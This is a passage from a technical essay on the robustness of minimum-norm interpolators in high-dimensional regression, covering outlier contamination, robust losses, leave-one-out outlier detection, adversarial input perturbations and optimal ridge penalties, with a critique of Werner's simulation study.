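Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, extend the bound to exact fits that minimise other norms. They also replace Gaussian features by a weaker "small-ball" condition: for every coefficient vector b, the prediction xᵀb must be at least κ times its root mean square with probability at least η, for some fixed positive κ and η. This permits heavy-tailed features. The root-mean-square excess error is then at most the larger of

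√8/(κ√η) · ‖e‖/√n and r*(2‖β‖ + ‖ν̂‖).

Here ν̂ is the minimum-norm fit to the errors alone, and r* measures how large a test error a coefficient vector of norm 1 can have while its predictions at the training points stay close to zero. The constants are loose. For Gaussian features, even the best choice of κ leaves a factor of about 24 in front of ‖e‖²/n.

Some norms favour simple structure, such as the ℓ₁ norm for sparse coefficients or the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) for matrices of low rank. If the true coefficients have that structure and p exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, the term in ‖β‖ disappears and the excess error is of order ‖e‖²/n. If there are also no errors, the fit recovers the true coefficients exactly. The Euclidean norm does not favour such structure, so its bound always includes a term in ‖β‖.

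Chinot and colleagues also show that no method can do much better against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose the true coefficients are zero and the adversary adds xᵢᵀh to every response. The data are then identical to clean data with true coefficients h, so any estimator must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. If the errors can have a mean square of up to 1,000, then for every estimator there is a case in which the excess error is at least 62.5 with probability 3/8. This argument requires the adversary to alter every response. When most responses are clean, they are inconsistent with the false effect, and a method can in principle use them.

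Worst-case and independent errors also have different effects under the ℓ₁ norm. Chinot and colleagues conjectured that even independent Gaussian noise would leave an error of order σ². *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (Wang, Donhauser and Yang, 2021) disproved this for independent Gaussian features and sparse coefficients, showing that the error is close to σ²/log(p/n) when p is much larger than n. In the paper's simulations with 400 points, the measured errors followed this formula, which gives about 0.26σ² at 20,000 features. For adversarial errors, order σ² is still the best possible.

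### A bound on the error and a breakdown point of zero

The interpolator is robust according to these results, but its breakdown point in classical robust statistics is zero. Both descriptions are correct. The bound is proportional to ‖e‖², so it is finite for any given errors but grows without limit as they grow, and the breakdown point of zero reflects only this lack of a limit. With 50 points, one outlier of 100 contributes 200 to ‖e‖²/n, and one of 10,000 contributes 2 million.

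If one response is wrong by a fixed amount c, its contribution c²/n tends to zero as n grows, so the bound improves even though the breakdown point, 1/n, gets worse.

### What remains of Werner's open question

The two 2020 papers had already supplied part of the theory for contaminated responses that Werner leaves to future work, under weaker assumptions than the simulation needs. But they do not describe the curve. The condition on weak directions fails when p is close to n, so the bound gives no peak there, and the bound does not apply when p < n. For independent features, its signal term grows with p, whereas the measured error falls.

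The theorems also don't cover feature contamination, because both proofs need the training rows to have the same distribution as new points. Treating the corrupted matrix as the true one and counting the resulting misfit as response error would preserve the identity at the training points, but not this shared distribution.

### Perturbed test inputs are a separate problem

An adversary may instead leave the training data alone and alter the inputs at prediction time. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study this for smooth functions of d inputs, with ordinary noise in the training responses. The adversary can move each new input up to a distance r, and the error is the largest squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and the true value at the original one. They ask how small a method can make this error in the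 worst case if it must fit every training response to within δ.

Fitting closely has a specific cost. The adversary can move an input onto a nearby training point, where the fit repeats that point's noise, and will choose the noisiest point within reach. If δ is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), the requirement to fit costs nothing in the rate. If δ stays below a fixed multiple of the noise level, the cost depends on nr^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within reach:

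- When nr^d is small, the extra error is of order nr^d.
- Once nr^d is about 1, the error no longer tends to zero.
- When nr^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the error grows like log(nr^d), and predicting zero everywhere is eventually better.

More data can therefore make a close fit worse, because it puts more noisy points within the adversary's reach. In one simulation with a single input and r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised the error of an exactly interpolating method from 1.233 to 2.246. The error of a local polynomial fit that did not interpolate fell from 0.191 to 0.121. Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under perturbations of up to 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313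 to 3.042.

Higher dimension gives some protection because the points are further apart. With 5,000 independent features, a new point is about 100 away from the nearest training point. Moving an input by r changes a linear fit's prediction by at most r‖β̂‖. In the running example, ‖β̂‖ is about 0.5 after training on clean data and 3.2 after training on data with five outliers of size 100. The true coefficients have length 4.5, so in both cases the same move can change the interpolator's prediction less than it can change the true function's value.

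Benign overfitting removes this protection. Peng and Yang cite a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang showing that the minimum-norm interpolator's error under perturbed inputs can diverge even while its ordinary test error tends to zero. An example is the benign sequence described earlier, with 20 strong features and weak features of total variance √n. The weak features must fit residuals with a squared length of about nσ², which requires coefficients with a squared length of about nσ²/√n = σ²√n. These coefficients barely affect predictions at ordinary new points, because the weak features hardly vary. But an adversary who can move the weak features by a fixed distance can change the prediction by an amount that grows without limit as n increases.

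## Do robust methods or removing outliers predict better?

A robust loss can cut the test error a hundredfold in small models. When p is much larger than n, a robust loss without a penalty stops helping because its best fit also reproduces every outlier, but deleting the outliers still helps. Werner concludes that plain interpolation beats every robust method at large p. The formulas support this for the Huber loss but not for interpolation on a subset of the data. Even when every training residual is zero, an analyst can find gross outliers by checking how well the other points predict each response.

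### Test errors of the robust methods

The table describes Werner's average test errors for 50 training points, independent centred features and outliers of 100.

| Method | Contaminated responses | Contaminated features |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | rises until p = n, then falls | resembles the clean curve |
| Huber loss | lowest at p = 20 if q = 0.1 and the SNR is at least 2; at larger q, rises to a peak at p = 50 or 100, then falls | peak moves from p = 100 at q = 0.1 to p = 500 at q = 0.5 |
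| Tukey loss | peak at p = 20 or 50 if the SNR is at least 2, then nearly constant | rises with p when q is large |
| SLTS | about 5,000 at every p when q = 0.5 | nearly constant |
| Interpolator on the SLTS subset | no marked peak at q = 0.1 and 0.25; at q = 0.5, peaks at p = 20, then falls steeply | falls slightly, then nearly constant |
| RRBoost | rises slightly with p, faster at q = 0.25 | rises slightly |
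| Interpolator on the RRBoost subset | peaks at p = 20, then falls | peaks at p = 20, then returns to its small-p level |

RRBoost runs only up to p = 1,250, for numerical reasons. Correlated features give similar curves with higher errors. When the features have a mean of 5 and the responses are contaminated, the Huber error at q = 0.1 and 0.25 rises with p instead of eventually falling.

The size of the outliers matters too. With 200 training points and outliers of 10,000, the Huber error at q = 0.1 and 0.25 is lowest at p = 20 and rises with p up to the largest models. At q = 0.5 and above, the error peaks at p = 2,000.

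Werner describes the interpolator's performance at large p in the abstract as "surpassing that of the robust alternatives". In the conclusion, Werner extends this claim to every covariance, feature mean, contamination fraction and outlier size in the study, and adds that plain interpolation would save a lot of computing time.

### Why the Huber loss loses at large p

A Huber fit with zero training error interpolates all the data, including the outliers. It can differ from the minimum-norm interpolator only by a vector v in the null space of X. With independent features, v adds about ‖v‖² to the test error unless it happens to point towards the missing signal, and an algorithm cannot find that direction from the training data. The minimum-norm fit should therefore predict better, as Werner found.

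Some of the Huber results come from fits that stopped before converging. With contaminated features and q = 0.25 or 0.5, the algorithm still uses all 100 permitted iterations at large p, so the test errors in those scenarios depend on where it stopped as well as on the loss.

### Deleting points at large p

Shen and colleagues prove that when p ≥ n and X has full row rank, the minimum-norm fit to any subset of the points is the projection of the full fit onto the span of that subset's rows. The same holds for each part of the fit separately, including X⁺e, the part that reproduces the errors. Projection cannot lengthen X⁺e, so with independent centred features, deleting points never raises the corruption error, whichever points the analyst deletes.

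Deleting points loses little signal because the full fit recovers little. In the running example (normal coefficients, an SNR of 5), the full fit at p = 5,000 recovers a signal variance of 20 × 50/5,000 = 0.2 on average. Interpolating a subset can therefore be worse than plain interpolation by at most 0.2 on average, even if the selection method keeps every outlier and discards only clean points. At p = 1,250 the limit is 0.8.

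The possible gain is much larger. The table gives expected excess errors at p = 5,000, where the zero predictor has an error of 20.

| Fraction q | All 50 points | A random 25 points | 25 clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.9 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| 0.25 | 44.1 | 32.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 70.4 | 45.1 | 19.9 |

Even discarding a random half of the data lowers the error, because it removes half of the outliers on average. At q = 0.1, deleting only the five outliers also gives an error of 19.9.

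These numbers contradict Werner's conclusion for subset interpolation. The paper plots the two methods in separate figures and gives no table of errors. At q = 0.1 the expected total test errors are 33.9 for plain interpolation and 23.9 for a clean subset, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot with a peak in the thousands. Werner describes both methods as ending near their clean-data levels, which doesn't establish that plain interpolation predicts better.

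When the features have a mean of 5, Werner's descriptions of the results conflict with the conclusion. With contaminated responses, the plain interpolator's error stays nearly as high as it is at small p, while interpolation on the SLTS subset behaves much as it does with centred features. At p = 5,000 and q = 0.25, the calculated excess error is about 614 for the plain fit and about 21 for a clean subset of 25. The clean subset has a lower error because deleting the outliers also removes the shift they add to every prediction.

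### Robust losses in small models

Werner's conclusion compares methods at the same large p. If each method may use its best model size, the Huber loss does far better than interpolation at q = 0.1. Large-sample theory predicts its error. Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, give equations for convex losses and general noise. For Gaussian features, the Huber loss without a penalty and s ≤ p < n, they reduce to

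p/n = a · Pr(|z| ≤ T),

(p/n) · E = a² · 𝔼[min(z², T²)], with T = δ/(1 − a).

Here E is the excess test error, 𝔼 is an average, and z is a training error (noise plus any outlier) plus an independent Gaussian variable of variance E. The unknowns are a and E. An outlier far beyond T contributes T² to the second equation, regardless of its size. If δ is infinite, a equals p/n and the equations reduce to the least-squares result, E = v · p/(n − p), where v is the effective noise variance.

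For p = 20, n = 50, σ² = 4, δ = 1.345 and five outliers, the calculated Huber error is E ≈ 6. On the same data, least squares has an error of 692, and the interpolator at p = 5,000 has an error of 29.9. With 12 outliers, the Huber error at p = 20 rises to about 55, which is worse than predicting zero. This agrees with Werner's finding that the minimum at p = 20 disappears at q = 0.25.

More data greatly improve predictions made with the Huber loss. With 200 training points, a tenth of them corrupted, its E is about 0.7 at p = 20 for outliers of size 100 or 10,000. The plain interpolator's expected error with outliers of size 10,000 is about 258,000 at p = 5 and 526,000 at p = 4,000.

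However, Werner gives the small models exactly the 20 relevant features at p = 20, an advantage analysts rarely have. An analyst with 5,000 candidate features would first have to find those 20. SLTS is designed to do this with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

Trimming half of the data worsens predictions when there are few outliers. Least squares on the 20 relevant features has an expected error of 3.3 if the analyst deletes only the five outliers, but deleting 20 clean points as well raises the error to 20.0, which is no better than predicting zero. Werner set SLTS to keep 25 points in every scenario, including those with clean data, so the comparison puts SLTS at a disadvantage at low contamination. Keeping 40 points, for example, would have removed all the outliers at q = 0.1 and left more data for the fit.

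At q = 0.5 there are as many corrupted points as clean ones, and SLTS can keep either group. If it fits an intercept, which is the default in the program Werner used, keeping the corrupted group shifts every prediction by about 100 and gives a test error of about 10,000. If SLTS kept each group in half of the runs, the average error would be about 5,000, which is the value Werner reports. The same mixture explains the peak at p = 20 for interpolation on the SLTS subset. With 25 corrupted points and 20 features, the expected error is about 50,000, and averaging with the other half of the runs reduces it to 25,000.

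### Why reweighting an exact fit changes nothing

Iteratively reweighted least squares gives point i the weight ψ(rᵢ)/rᵢ, where ψ is the derivative of the loss. For the Huber loss, this weight is 1 for all small residuals, so a procedure that starts from an exact fit returns the same fit.

Unequal weights would not help either. Let W be a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The weighted minimum-norm fit is

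(W^½X)⁺W^½y = XᵀW^½(W^½KW^½)⁻¹W^½y = XᵀK⁻¹y,

because the weights cancel. Only a weight of exactly zero, which deletes the point, makes a difference. The Tukey loss can assign such weights, but only when the procedure starts from a fit that misses some points by a wide margin.

### A penalty makes robust losses useful again

Suppose the analyst adds a ridge penalty and minimises

ΣL(rᵢ) + (nλ/2)‖b‖².

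Setting the gradient to zero gives b = Xᵀψ(r)/(nλ). The fit is again a weighted sum of the training rows, but the Huber loss limits each row's weight to at most δ/(nλ) in absolute value.

At p = 5,000 in the running example, the minimum-norm interpolator gives an outlier of 100 a weight of about 100/5,000 = 0.02. With δ = 1.345 and nλ = 1,345, the weight cannot exceed 0.001, which is about the weight the interpolator gives a typical clean response. Each row has a squared length of about 5,000, so the five outliers' contribution to the test error falls from about 10 to about 0.03. The total test error is about 19.9, as it would be if the analyst had deleted the outliers. However, the fit no longer reproduces the training responses.

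*Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) derives exact errors for such penalised fits with squared, absolute and Huber losses, as the numbers of points and features grow in a fixed ratio. In its main case, an outlier's response is Gaussian noise unrelated to its features, and the other points have Gaussian noise with a different variance. The paper compares the three losses with the Bayes-optimal estimator, the best possible for an analyst who knows all the distributions.

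With optimal tuning, Huber loss clearly outperforms squared loss when the outliers are very noisy and moderately common. As the outliers' noise variance falls, the best Huber threshold δ grows and becomes infinite at a finite value of that variance. Below this value, the two losses are the same. In one example with ten points per feature and 30% outliers, the threshold becomes infinite when the outliers are less noisy than the ordinary points. For rare but very noisy outliers, Huber's advantage also shrinks as the number of points per feature grows, because squared loss averages over more data.

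The Huber loss can predict worse than squared loss if δ is not tuned. In one example, 60% of the points are outliers, and their noise variance is half that of the other points. As the amount of data grows, the prediction error on data with the same mix approaches its optimum under squared loss and under the Huber loss with tuned δ, but not under the Huber loss with δ fixed at 1.

### Tuning on contaminated data

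An analyst usually chooses the penalty and the threshold by testing on held-out data, which contain outliers too. Vilucchio and colleagues show that this can select the wrong fit. If a fraction ε of the responses are pure noise, the average response at x is (1 − ε) times the true signal. The coefficient vector that best predicts contaminated data therefore has the right direction but only 1 − ε times the right length. With ε = 0.3 and unlimited data, squared loss leaves an error on clean points equal to 0.3² = 9% of the signal variance. The absolute and Huber losses also leave a positive error in this limit. Correcting the length requires clean held-out data or prior knowledge of the correct length.

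Werner's outliers keep the signal and add 100 to it, so the averages do not mislead in this way. With centred features, the expected errors on contaminated and clean new data differ by a constant, and both criteria favour the same fit. But random variation can still reverse the ranking. Suppose the analyst compares the plain fit at p = 5,000 with one from which the five outliers are gone, using 50 new points of which five are 100 too high. The two fits' predictions differ by about 3.2 at a typical point, so the outliers add a random term to the comparison with a standard deviation of

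2 × 100 × 3.2 × √5/50 ≈ 28.

The true difference in error is only 10. Comparing median errors instead of mean errors would limit the outliers' influence.

### Heavy tails and the Tukey loss

Adomaityte and colleagues extend the analysis to heavy-tailed noise and features. They use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but their simulations agree closely with the results. When the noise has infinite variance, the average error is finite with the Huber loss but not with squared loss. Without enough ridge penalty, however, the Huber loss does not reach the Bayes-optimal error even at its best threshold, whereas in the classical setting with few features a well-chosen threshold is enough. When both the penalty and the threshold are tuned, the Huber error is at or very close to the optimum at every contamination level they tried.

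If the total noise variance stays fixed, the optimal error falls as the tails become heavier, because a few large errors then account for much of the variance and the other responses are more accurate. Squared loss does not benefit from this because its error depends only on the variance.

Heavy-tailed features can speed up learning. When features have finite variance, the error falls in proportion to p/n once data are plentiful. When features have infinite variance but the noise has finite variance, the error falls faster, because a point with very large features and ordinary noise determines the coefficients precisely. Werner-style feature contamination doesn't help in this way, because the responses don't depend on the corrupted values.

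Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* that the Tukey loss can do better than the Huber loss for a model with contaminated noise, when both losses are optimally tuned. The result concerns the global minimum, which an algorithm may not reach.

Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, ran gradient descent on the Tukey loss from 30 random starting points for each dataset of 200 features. Above a certain ratio of points to features, which depends on the SNR, all the runs reached the same solution. Below it, different starting points led to very different fits. Their theory covers the case of more points than features, but the starting point matters at least as much when p > n. Werner's nearly constant Tukey errors may therefore reflect the starting point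 and the optimiser more than the loss.

### Finding outliers when every training residual is zero

An exact fit has no training residuals to inspect, but each response still has a leave-one-out residual. This is the difference between yᵢ and the prediction for point i by a minimum-norm fit to the other n − 1 points. Calculating it takes no refitting:

dᵢ = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ/[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

To derive the formula, replace yᵢ by the prediction from the other points, yᵢ − dᵢ, and leave the other responses alone. The fit to the other points now reproduces all n responses. It is also the shortest vector that does so, because any exact fit to all n points must fit the other n − 1 as well. It is a weighted sum of the other rows, so row i has weight zero. The weights of a minimum-norm fit are K⁻¹ times the responses, hence

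[K⁻¹y]ᵢ − dᵢ[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 0,

which gives the formula.

Shen and colleagues obtain it from their projection theorem and credit an earlier derivation to Hastie and colleagues, who used ridge regression. The ridge version divides each training residual by one minus the point's leverage, and *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) proves it for kernel models. As the penalty goes to zero, the residual and one minus the leverage both go to zero, but their ratio converges to dᵢ.

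In the two-point example with responses 12 and 3, K⁻¹y = (7, −2) and both diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are 2/3. Dividing the entries of K⁻¹y by 2/3 gives leave-one-out residuals of 10.5 and −3. Fitting the second point alone gives coefficients (0, 1.5, 1.5), which predict 1.5 for the first point. This confirms the first residual, since 12 − 1.5 = 10.5.

In the running example at p = 5,000, the five outliers have leave-one-out residuals near 100, while the clean points' residuals have a standard deviation of about 6. A cut-off at three or four times a robust measure of spread, such as the scaled median absolute residual, would flag all five outliers and few clean points. Deleting the outliers lowers the expected error from 29.9 to 19.9. The computation needs only the inverse of a 50-by-50 matrix, so it keeps most of the speed advantage that Werner claims for plain interpolation.

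In this case the outliers are almost as easy to see in the raw responses, at 100 against a standard deviation of 4.9, because the fit explains so little of the signal. Leave-one-out residuals are more useful when the fit predicts well. In the correlated design with uniform coefficients, an SNR of 5 and q = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 18 for the clean responses and about 11.5 for their leave-one-out residuals. An outlier of 100 is therefore five or six standard deviations out in the raw responses but nearly nine in the residuals. Deleting the outliers also improves prediction there, reducing the excess error from 78 to roughly the 50 of clean data, far below the zero predictor's 272.

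The average squared leave-one-out residual is a common estimate of test error, but outliers make it far too large. In the running example it is about 1,030, while the interpolator's total error on clean new points is 33.9.

Contaminated features are easier to find from the diagonal of K, where the entries for corrupted rows are about 1,000 times as large as the others.

### Detection near p = n

Leave-one-out residuals become less informative as p approaches n, because the fit to the remaining points becomes erratic. The table shows the root-mean-square residual of a clean point when five other points have outliers of 100.

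| Features p | Typical clean residual | Outlier of 100 relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 71 | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 32 | 3.1 times |
| 200 | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 500 | 12 | 8.7 times |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 17 times |

At p = 100, larger outliers are hardly easier to find, because they also enlarge the clean points' leave-one-out residuals. When a clean point is left out, all five outliers remain in the data. However large the outliers are, the ratio of their residuals to those of the clean points cannot exceed about √(50/5) ≈ 3.2.

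At p = n the formula can fail completely. If K has one eigenvalue λ_min far smaller than the others, with eigenvector u, then K⁻¹ is close to uuᵀ/λ_min, and

dᵢ ≈ uᵀy/uᵢ.

Because the numerator is the same for every point, the largest residual belongs to the point with the smallest entry in u, whether or not its response is wrong. An analyst whose model is near the threshold should therefore look for outliers using a much larger or much smaller model, or a ridge penalty.

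### How far one point moves the coefficients

The leave-one-out residual also gives a point's influence. Deleting point i changes the coefficients by dᵢ times the i-th column of X⁺, so the squared change is

‖β̂ − β̂₍₋ᵢ₎‖² = dᵢ²[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

At p = 5,000 this is about 2.0 for an outlier of 100 and 0.007 for an average clean point.

Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, works out how such influences vary across a training set when n and p are comparable, for convex losses with a positive ridge penalty and Gaussian features. For squared loss with Gaussian noise, the influences follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, multiplied by a factor proportional to the test error. The extension to noisy responses is a conjecture. If it holds, about 0.3% of ordinary points should have an influence more than nine times the average, whereas the outliers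 in the example have about 300 times the average clean influence.

A point can have high influence without being wrong. Cui finds that in classification, points near the boundary between classes tend to have the most influence, and these may be the most informative ones. Deleting every influential point could therefore remove useful data.

### Outliers that hide one another

Leaving out one point at a time can miss outliers that affect each other's predictions. Suppose two training rows have equal length and a correlation of 0.95, both responses are 100 too high, and the other rows are nearly perpendicular to them. If the analyst leaves out one of the two, the other raises its prediction by 95, so only 5 of the error remains in its residual. Leaving out both gives residuals of about 100 each.

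The derivation above also works for a group G of points. Their residuals when all of them are left out are

d_G = ([K⁻¹]_GG)⁻¹[K⁻¹y]_G,

where [K⁻¹]_GG contains the rows and columns of K⁻¹ that belong to the group. Each calculation is cheap, but the number of groups grows quickly: 50 points form 1,225 pairs and about 2.1 million groups of five. Cui leaves the influence of groups to future work and expects the dependence between points within a group to make it difficult.

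This problem is largely absent with independent features at p = 5,000, because the rows are nearly perpendicular. It returns if the features have a nonzero mean, because every row then shares a direction. With a mean of 5 and half of the responses 100 too high, the fit to the other points predicts about 50 everywhere. The residuals are near +50 for corrupted points and near −50 for clean ones, so their size doesn't show which points are corrupted. Corruption is even harder to find when it looks like an effect of a strong direction. The other corrupted points then show the same false effect, and the fit predicts more than nine tenths of each error from them.

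## When is an exact fit better than stopping short of it?

With independent features and a signal that favours no direction, some ridge penalty always gives a lower expected error than an exact fit to noisy data. On clean data with p far above n the difference is negligible, but with gross outliers the best penalty shrinks the fit almost to zero. At a high SNR, though, a fit that stops so far short that its training error equals the noise variance predicts worse than an exact one. If the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, the exact fit can be the best ridge fit, because the many low-variance directions already act as a penalty.

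### The best ridge penalty

Multiplying the ridge objective by n turns it into ‖y − Xb‖² + t‖b‖², where t = nλ is the total penalty. The singular vectors of X divide the feature space into p perpendicular directions. Let kᵢ be the eigenvalue of XᵀX along direction i. When p > n, n of these are the eigenvalues of K and the rest are zero. Ridge regression keeps a share kᵢ/(kᵢ + t) of the true coefficient along direction i, and the noise and outliers add an error with mean square kᵢv/(kᵢ + t)², where v = σ² + qc² is again the effective noise variance. If the signal has no preferred direction, its squared coefficient along each direction averages ‖β‖²/p. The expected squared error along direction i is then

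(t²‖β‖²/p + kᵢv)/(kᵢ + t)².

Its derivative with respect to t is

2kᵢ(t‖β‖²/p − v)/(kᵢ + t)³,

which is negative for small t, positive for large t and zero at the same t in every direction with kᵢ > 0. The best total penalty is therefore

nλ = p(σ² + qc²)/‖β‖².

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves this for ordinary noise and independent Gaussian features. The result holds for every fixed β because the singular directions of such features are randomly oriented. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) obtains the same penalty for correlated features in the large-sample limit, provided the coefficients are randomly oriented. By the earlier rotation argument, the outliers enter through v.

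In the running example at p = 5,000, the best total penalty on clean data is 5,000 × 4/20 = 1,000. The eigenvalues of K are close to 5,000, so this penalty shrinks the minimum-norm interpolator to about five sixths of its size. With five outliers of 100, the best penalty rises to 5,000 × 1,004/20 = 251,000, which shrinks the interpolator to about 2% of its size.

The same change appears in the degrees of freedom, classically defined as the sum of the covariances between each response and its fitted value, divided by σ². Patil and colleagues point out that every interpolator has exactly n degrees of freedom by this definition. For ridge regression, the number is the sum of kᵢ/(kᵢ + t), which here is about 42 out of 50 with the best penalty for clean data and about 1 with the best penalty for contaminated data.

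The table compares expected excess errors with no penalty and with the best penalty. The ridge values are approximate. The zero predictor has an error of 20.

| Features p | Clean, no penalty | Clean, best ridge | Outliers, no penalty | Outliers, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 692 | 19.1 |
| 40 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 4,462 | 19.5 |
| 50 | infinite | 7.2 | infinite | 19.6 |
| 60 | 25.6 | 8.7 | 5,581 | 19.7 |
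| 100 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 1,034 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 129.8 | 19.96 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 29.9 | 20.00 |

With outliers, the best ridge fit is never much better than predicting zero. Ridge regression applies the same squared loss to the five bad responses as to the other 45, so it can only reduce their effect by shrinking the whole fit. At p = 20, fitting the same data with the Huber loss gives an error of about 6.

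### Why the peak disappears

At the best penalty, the expected error along direction i is v/(kᵢ + t). This never exceeds ‖β‖²/p, the error from setting that coefficient to zero. Without a penalty, the expected error is v/kᵢ, which has no upper limit. For clean data at p = n = 50, the smallest eigenvalue is typically about 0.006, so its direction contributes about 670 to the error of the exact fit. The best penalty in this case is 10, which reduces that contribution to 0.4.

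Nakkiran and colleagues use this formula to prove that the expected test error of optimally tuned ridge regression never rises with n. An additional training point never lowers any eigenvalue of XᵀX, and the best penalty does not depend on n, so every term in the formula stays the same or falls. They prove the same for any larger fixed penalty. They also construct a non-Gaussian example, with noise whose variance depends on the features, in which more data increases the error even at the best penalty, so the result does depend on the assumptions.

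They also prove that with optimal tuning, larger models are never worse, but only in a setting where each larger model captures more of the signal. In Werner's design, the features after the twentieth carry no signal, so the error of the properly penalised fit rises steadily from p = 20, as the table shows, with no second descent. The second descent of the unpenalised fit is only a recovery from the peak that the missing penalty caused. Werner's comparison does not include ridge regression.

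### How closely should a good fit follow the training data?

*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) shows that a traditional rule of thumb is wrong for overparameterised regression at high SNR. The rule says that training error should not fall much below the noise variance, since anything lower means fitting noise.

They let n and p grow in a fixed ratio γ = p/n > 1 and draw the true coefficients at random with no preferred direction, scaled so that the signal has variance one, so their σ² is 1/SNR. They consider all estimators that are linear in the responses, including ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolator. For this class, they define the cost of not fitting as the lowest prediction error among estimators whose average training error is at least ε², minus the lowest prediction error without that restriction.

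For independent features, the cost is zero as long as ε² is below a threshold of approximately

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ)

when σ² is small. Above the threshold the cost is positive, and once ε² exceeds a certain multiple of σ⁴, it is at least proportional to ε². Since the threshold shrinks like σ⁴, the training error of an optimal fit must become far smaller than the noise variance as the noise becomes weak.

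The ridge formulas explain where the fourth power comes from. At the best penalty, the expected training error is v times the average of t/(kᵢ + t) over the n eigenvalues of K. When p is much larger than n, every kᵢ is close to p, and the training error becomes

v²/(v + ‖β‖²).

The best fit leaves a share v/(v + ‖β‖²) of each response unexplained, which is the share of the response variance due to errors. Squaring that share and multiplying by the response variance gives the formula v²/(v + ‖β‖²). This is about v²/‖β‖² when v is small compared with ‖β‖², and nearly v when v is large.

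| Case | Noise variance | Training error of the best linear fit | Share of noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR of 100, p = 2n | 0.2 | 0.004 | 2% |
| Running example, clean, p = 5,000 | 4 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Running example, five outliers, p = 5,000 | 1,004 | 984 | 98% |

The last row uses the effective noise variance. Heavy contamination leaves so little signal in the responses that fitting them closely gains almost nothing.

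In the first row, where ‖β‖² = 20, the data contain no information about half of the directions, so any linear estimator loses 10 units of signal variance on average. Beyond that, ridge with the best penalty adds an error of about 0.19, and the exact fit adds about 0.20. A ridge fit whose training error equals the noise variance requires a penalty about nine times the best one and adds about 0.42. Stopping at the noise level therefore roughly doubles this added error, but raises the total only from 10.2 to 10.4.

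The theorem requires near-interpolation, but not an exact fit. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, for small σ², the minimum-norm interpolator's error exceeds that of the best linear estimator by about σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³). This gap is positive whenever there is noise, but it shrinks quickly as the SNR or p/n grows.

Their result extends to almost all estimators, linear or not, if both the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian. Gross outliers are not Gaussian, so the 98% in the table applies only to linear estimators. A method that first identifies the five outliers can leave them out and fit the other 45 points closely. The theorem also covers correlated features, but its bounds become vacuous when the ratio of the largest to the smallest feature variance is very large, as it is in most examples of benign overfitting.

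### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Weak features act as a penalty, so an explicit one can be unnecessary. In the earlier example with 20 relevant features of variance 1 and 4,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, the weak features together act as a penalty of about 4, which is also the best penalty for a ridge regression on the 20 relevant features alone. The exact fit therefore does as well as that regression, with an error of about 2.3, and adding an explicit penalty would increase the error.

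Under Ullah and Welsh's general rule for noise features, the best explicit penalty is the ideal penalty minus the penalty the noise features already supply. With 8,000 weak features instead of 4,000, the best explicit penalty would be about −4. With five outliers of 100, the ideal penalty rises to 1,004 and the best explicit penalty to about 1,000. Applying that explicit penalty lowers the error from about 480 to about 19.

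In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from gene activity in the liver. With 50 randomly chosen genes, each measurement had a clear best ridge penalty above zero. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements, and for four others a penalty near zero was almost as good as the best.

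They then simulated 64 points whose features all have the same coefficient and a small positive correlation, at an SNR of 10. The signal lies entirely along the highest-variance direction, which weights all features equally. Beyond about 600 features, the best penalty was negative, and with 1,000 features it was −150. A regression on the strong direction alone would need a penalty of only about 10, but the other 999 directions supply about 1,000. A negative penalty cancels part of this excess, but it can't cancel all of it because it also magnifies the noise that the weak directions absorb.

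A ridge fit with a negative penalty overshoots the training responses. With eigenvalues near 1,000 and a penalty of −150, the fitted response along a weak direction is about 18% too large. Training error is then positive, as it is with a positive penalty, so the fit with zero training error lies inside a continuous range of fits rather than at its end.

The penalty must stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of K, because the formula divides by zero at that value. Kobak and colleagues encountered this limit in an experiment with 64 images of handwritten digits and 2,000 random wave-shaped features. Of their 100 training sets, 80 had a smallest eigenvalue above 100, and for these the best penalty was about −80. For the other 20, the error diverged at various penalties between −100 and 0.

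Werner's correlated design has the same covariance structure, and the coefficients determine the sign of the best penalty. Normal coefficients have no preferred direction, so the best penalty for clean data at p = 5,000 and an SNR of 5 is about 1,250. Uniform coefficients put most of the signal in the strong direction, and an approximate calculation gives a best penalty several hundred below zero. This negative penalty lowers the excess error of about 50 by only about 0.1. With five outliers of 100, the best penalty for the uniform coefficients becomes positive, at about 6,000, and lowers the error from 78 to about 70. Deleting the outliers would lower it to about 50.

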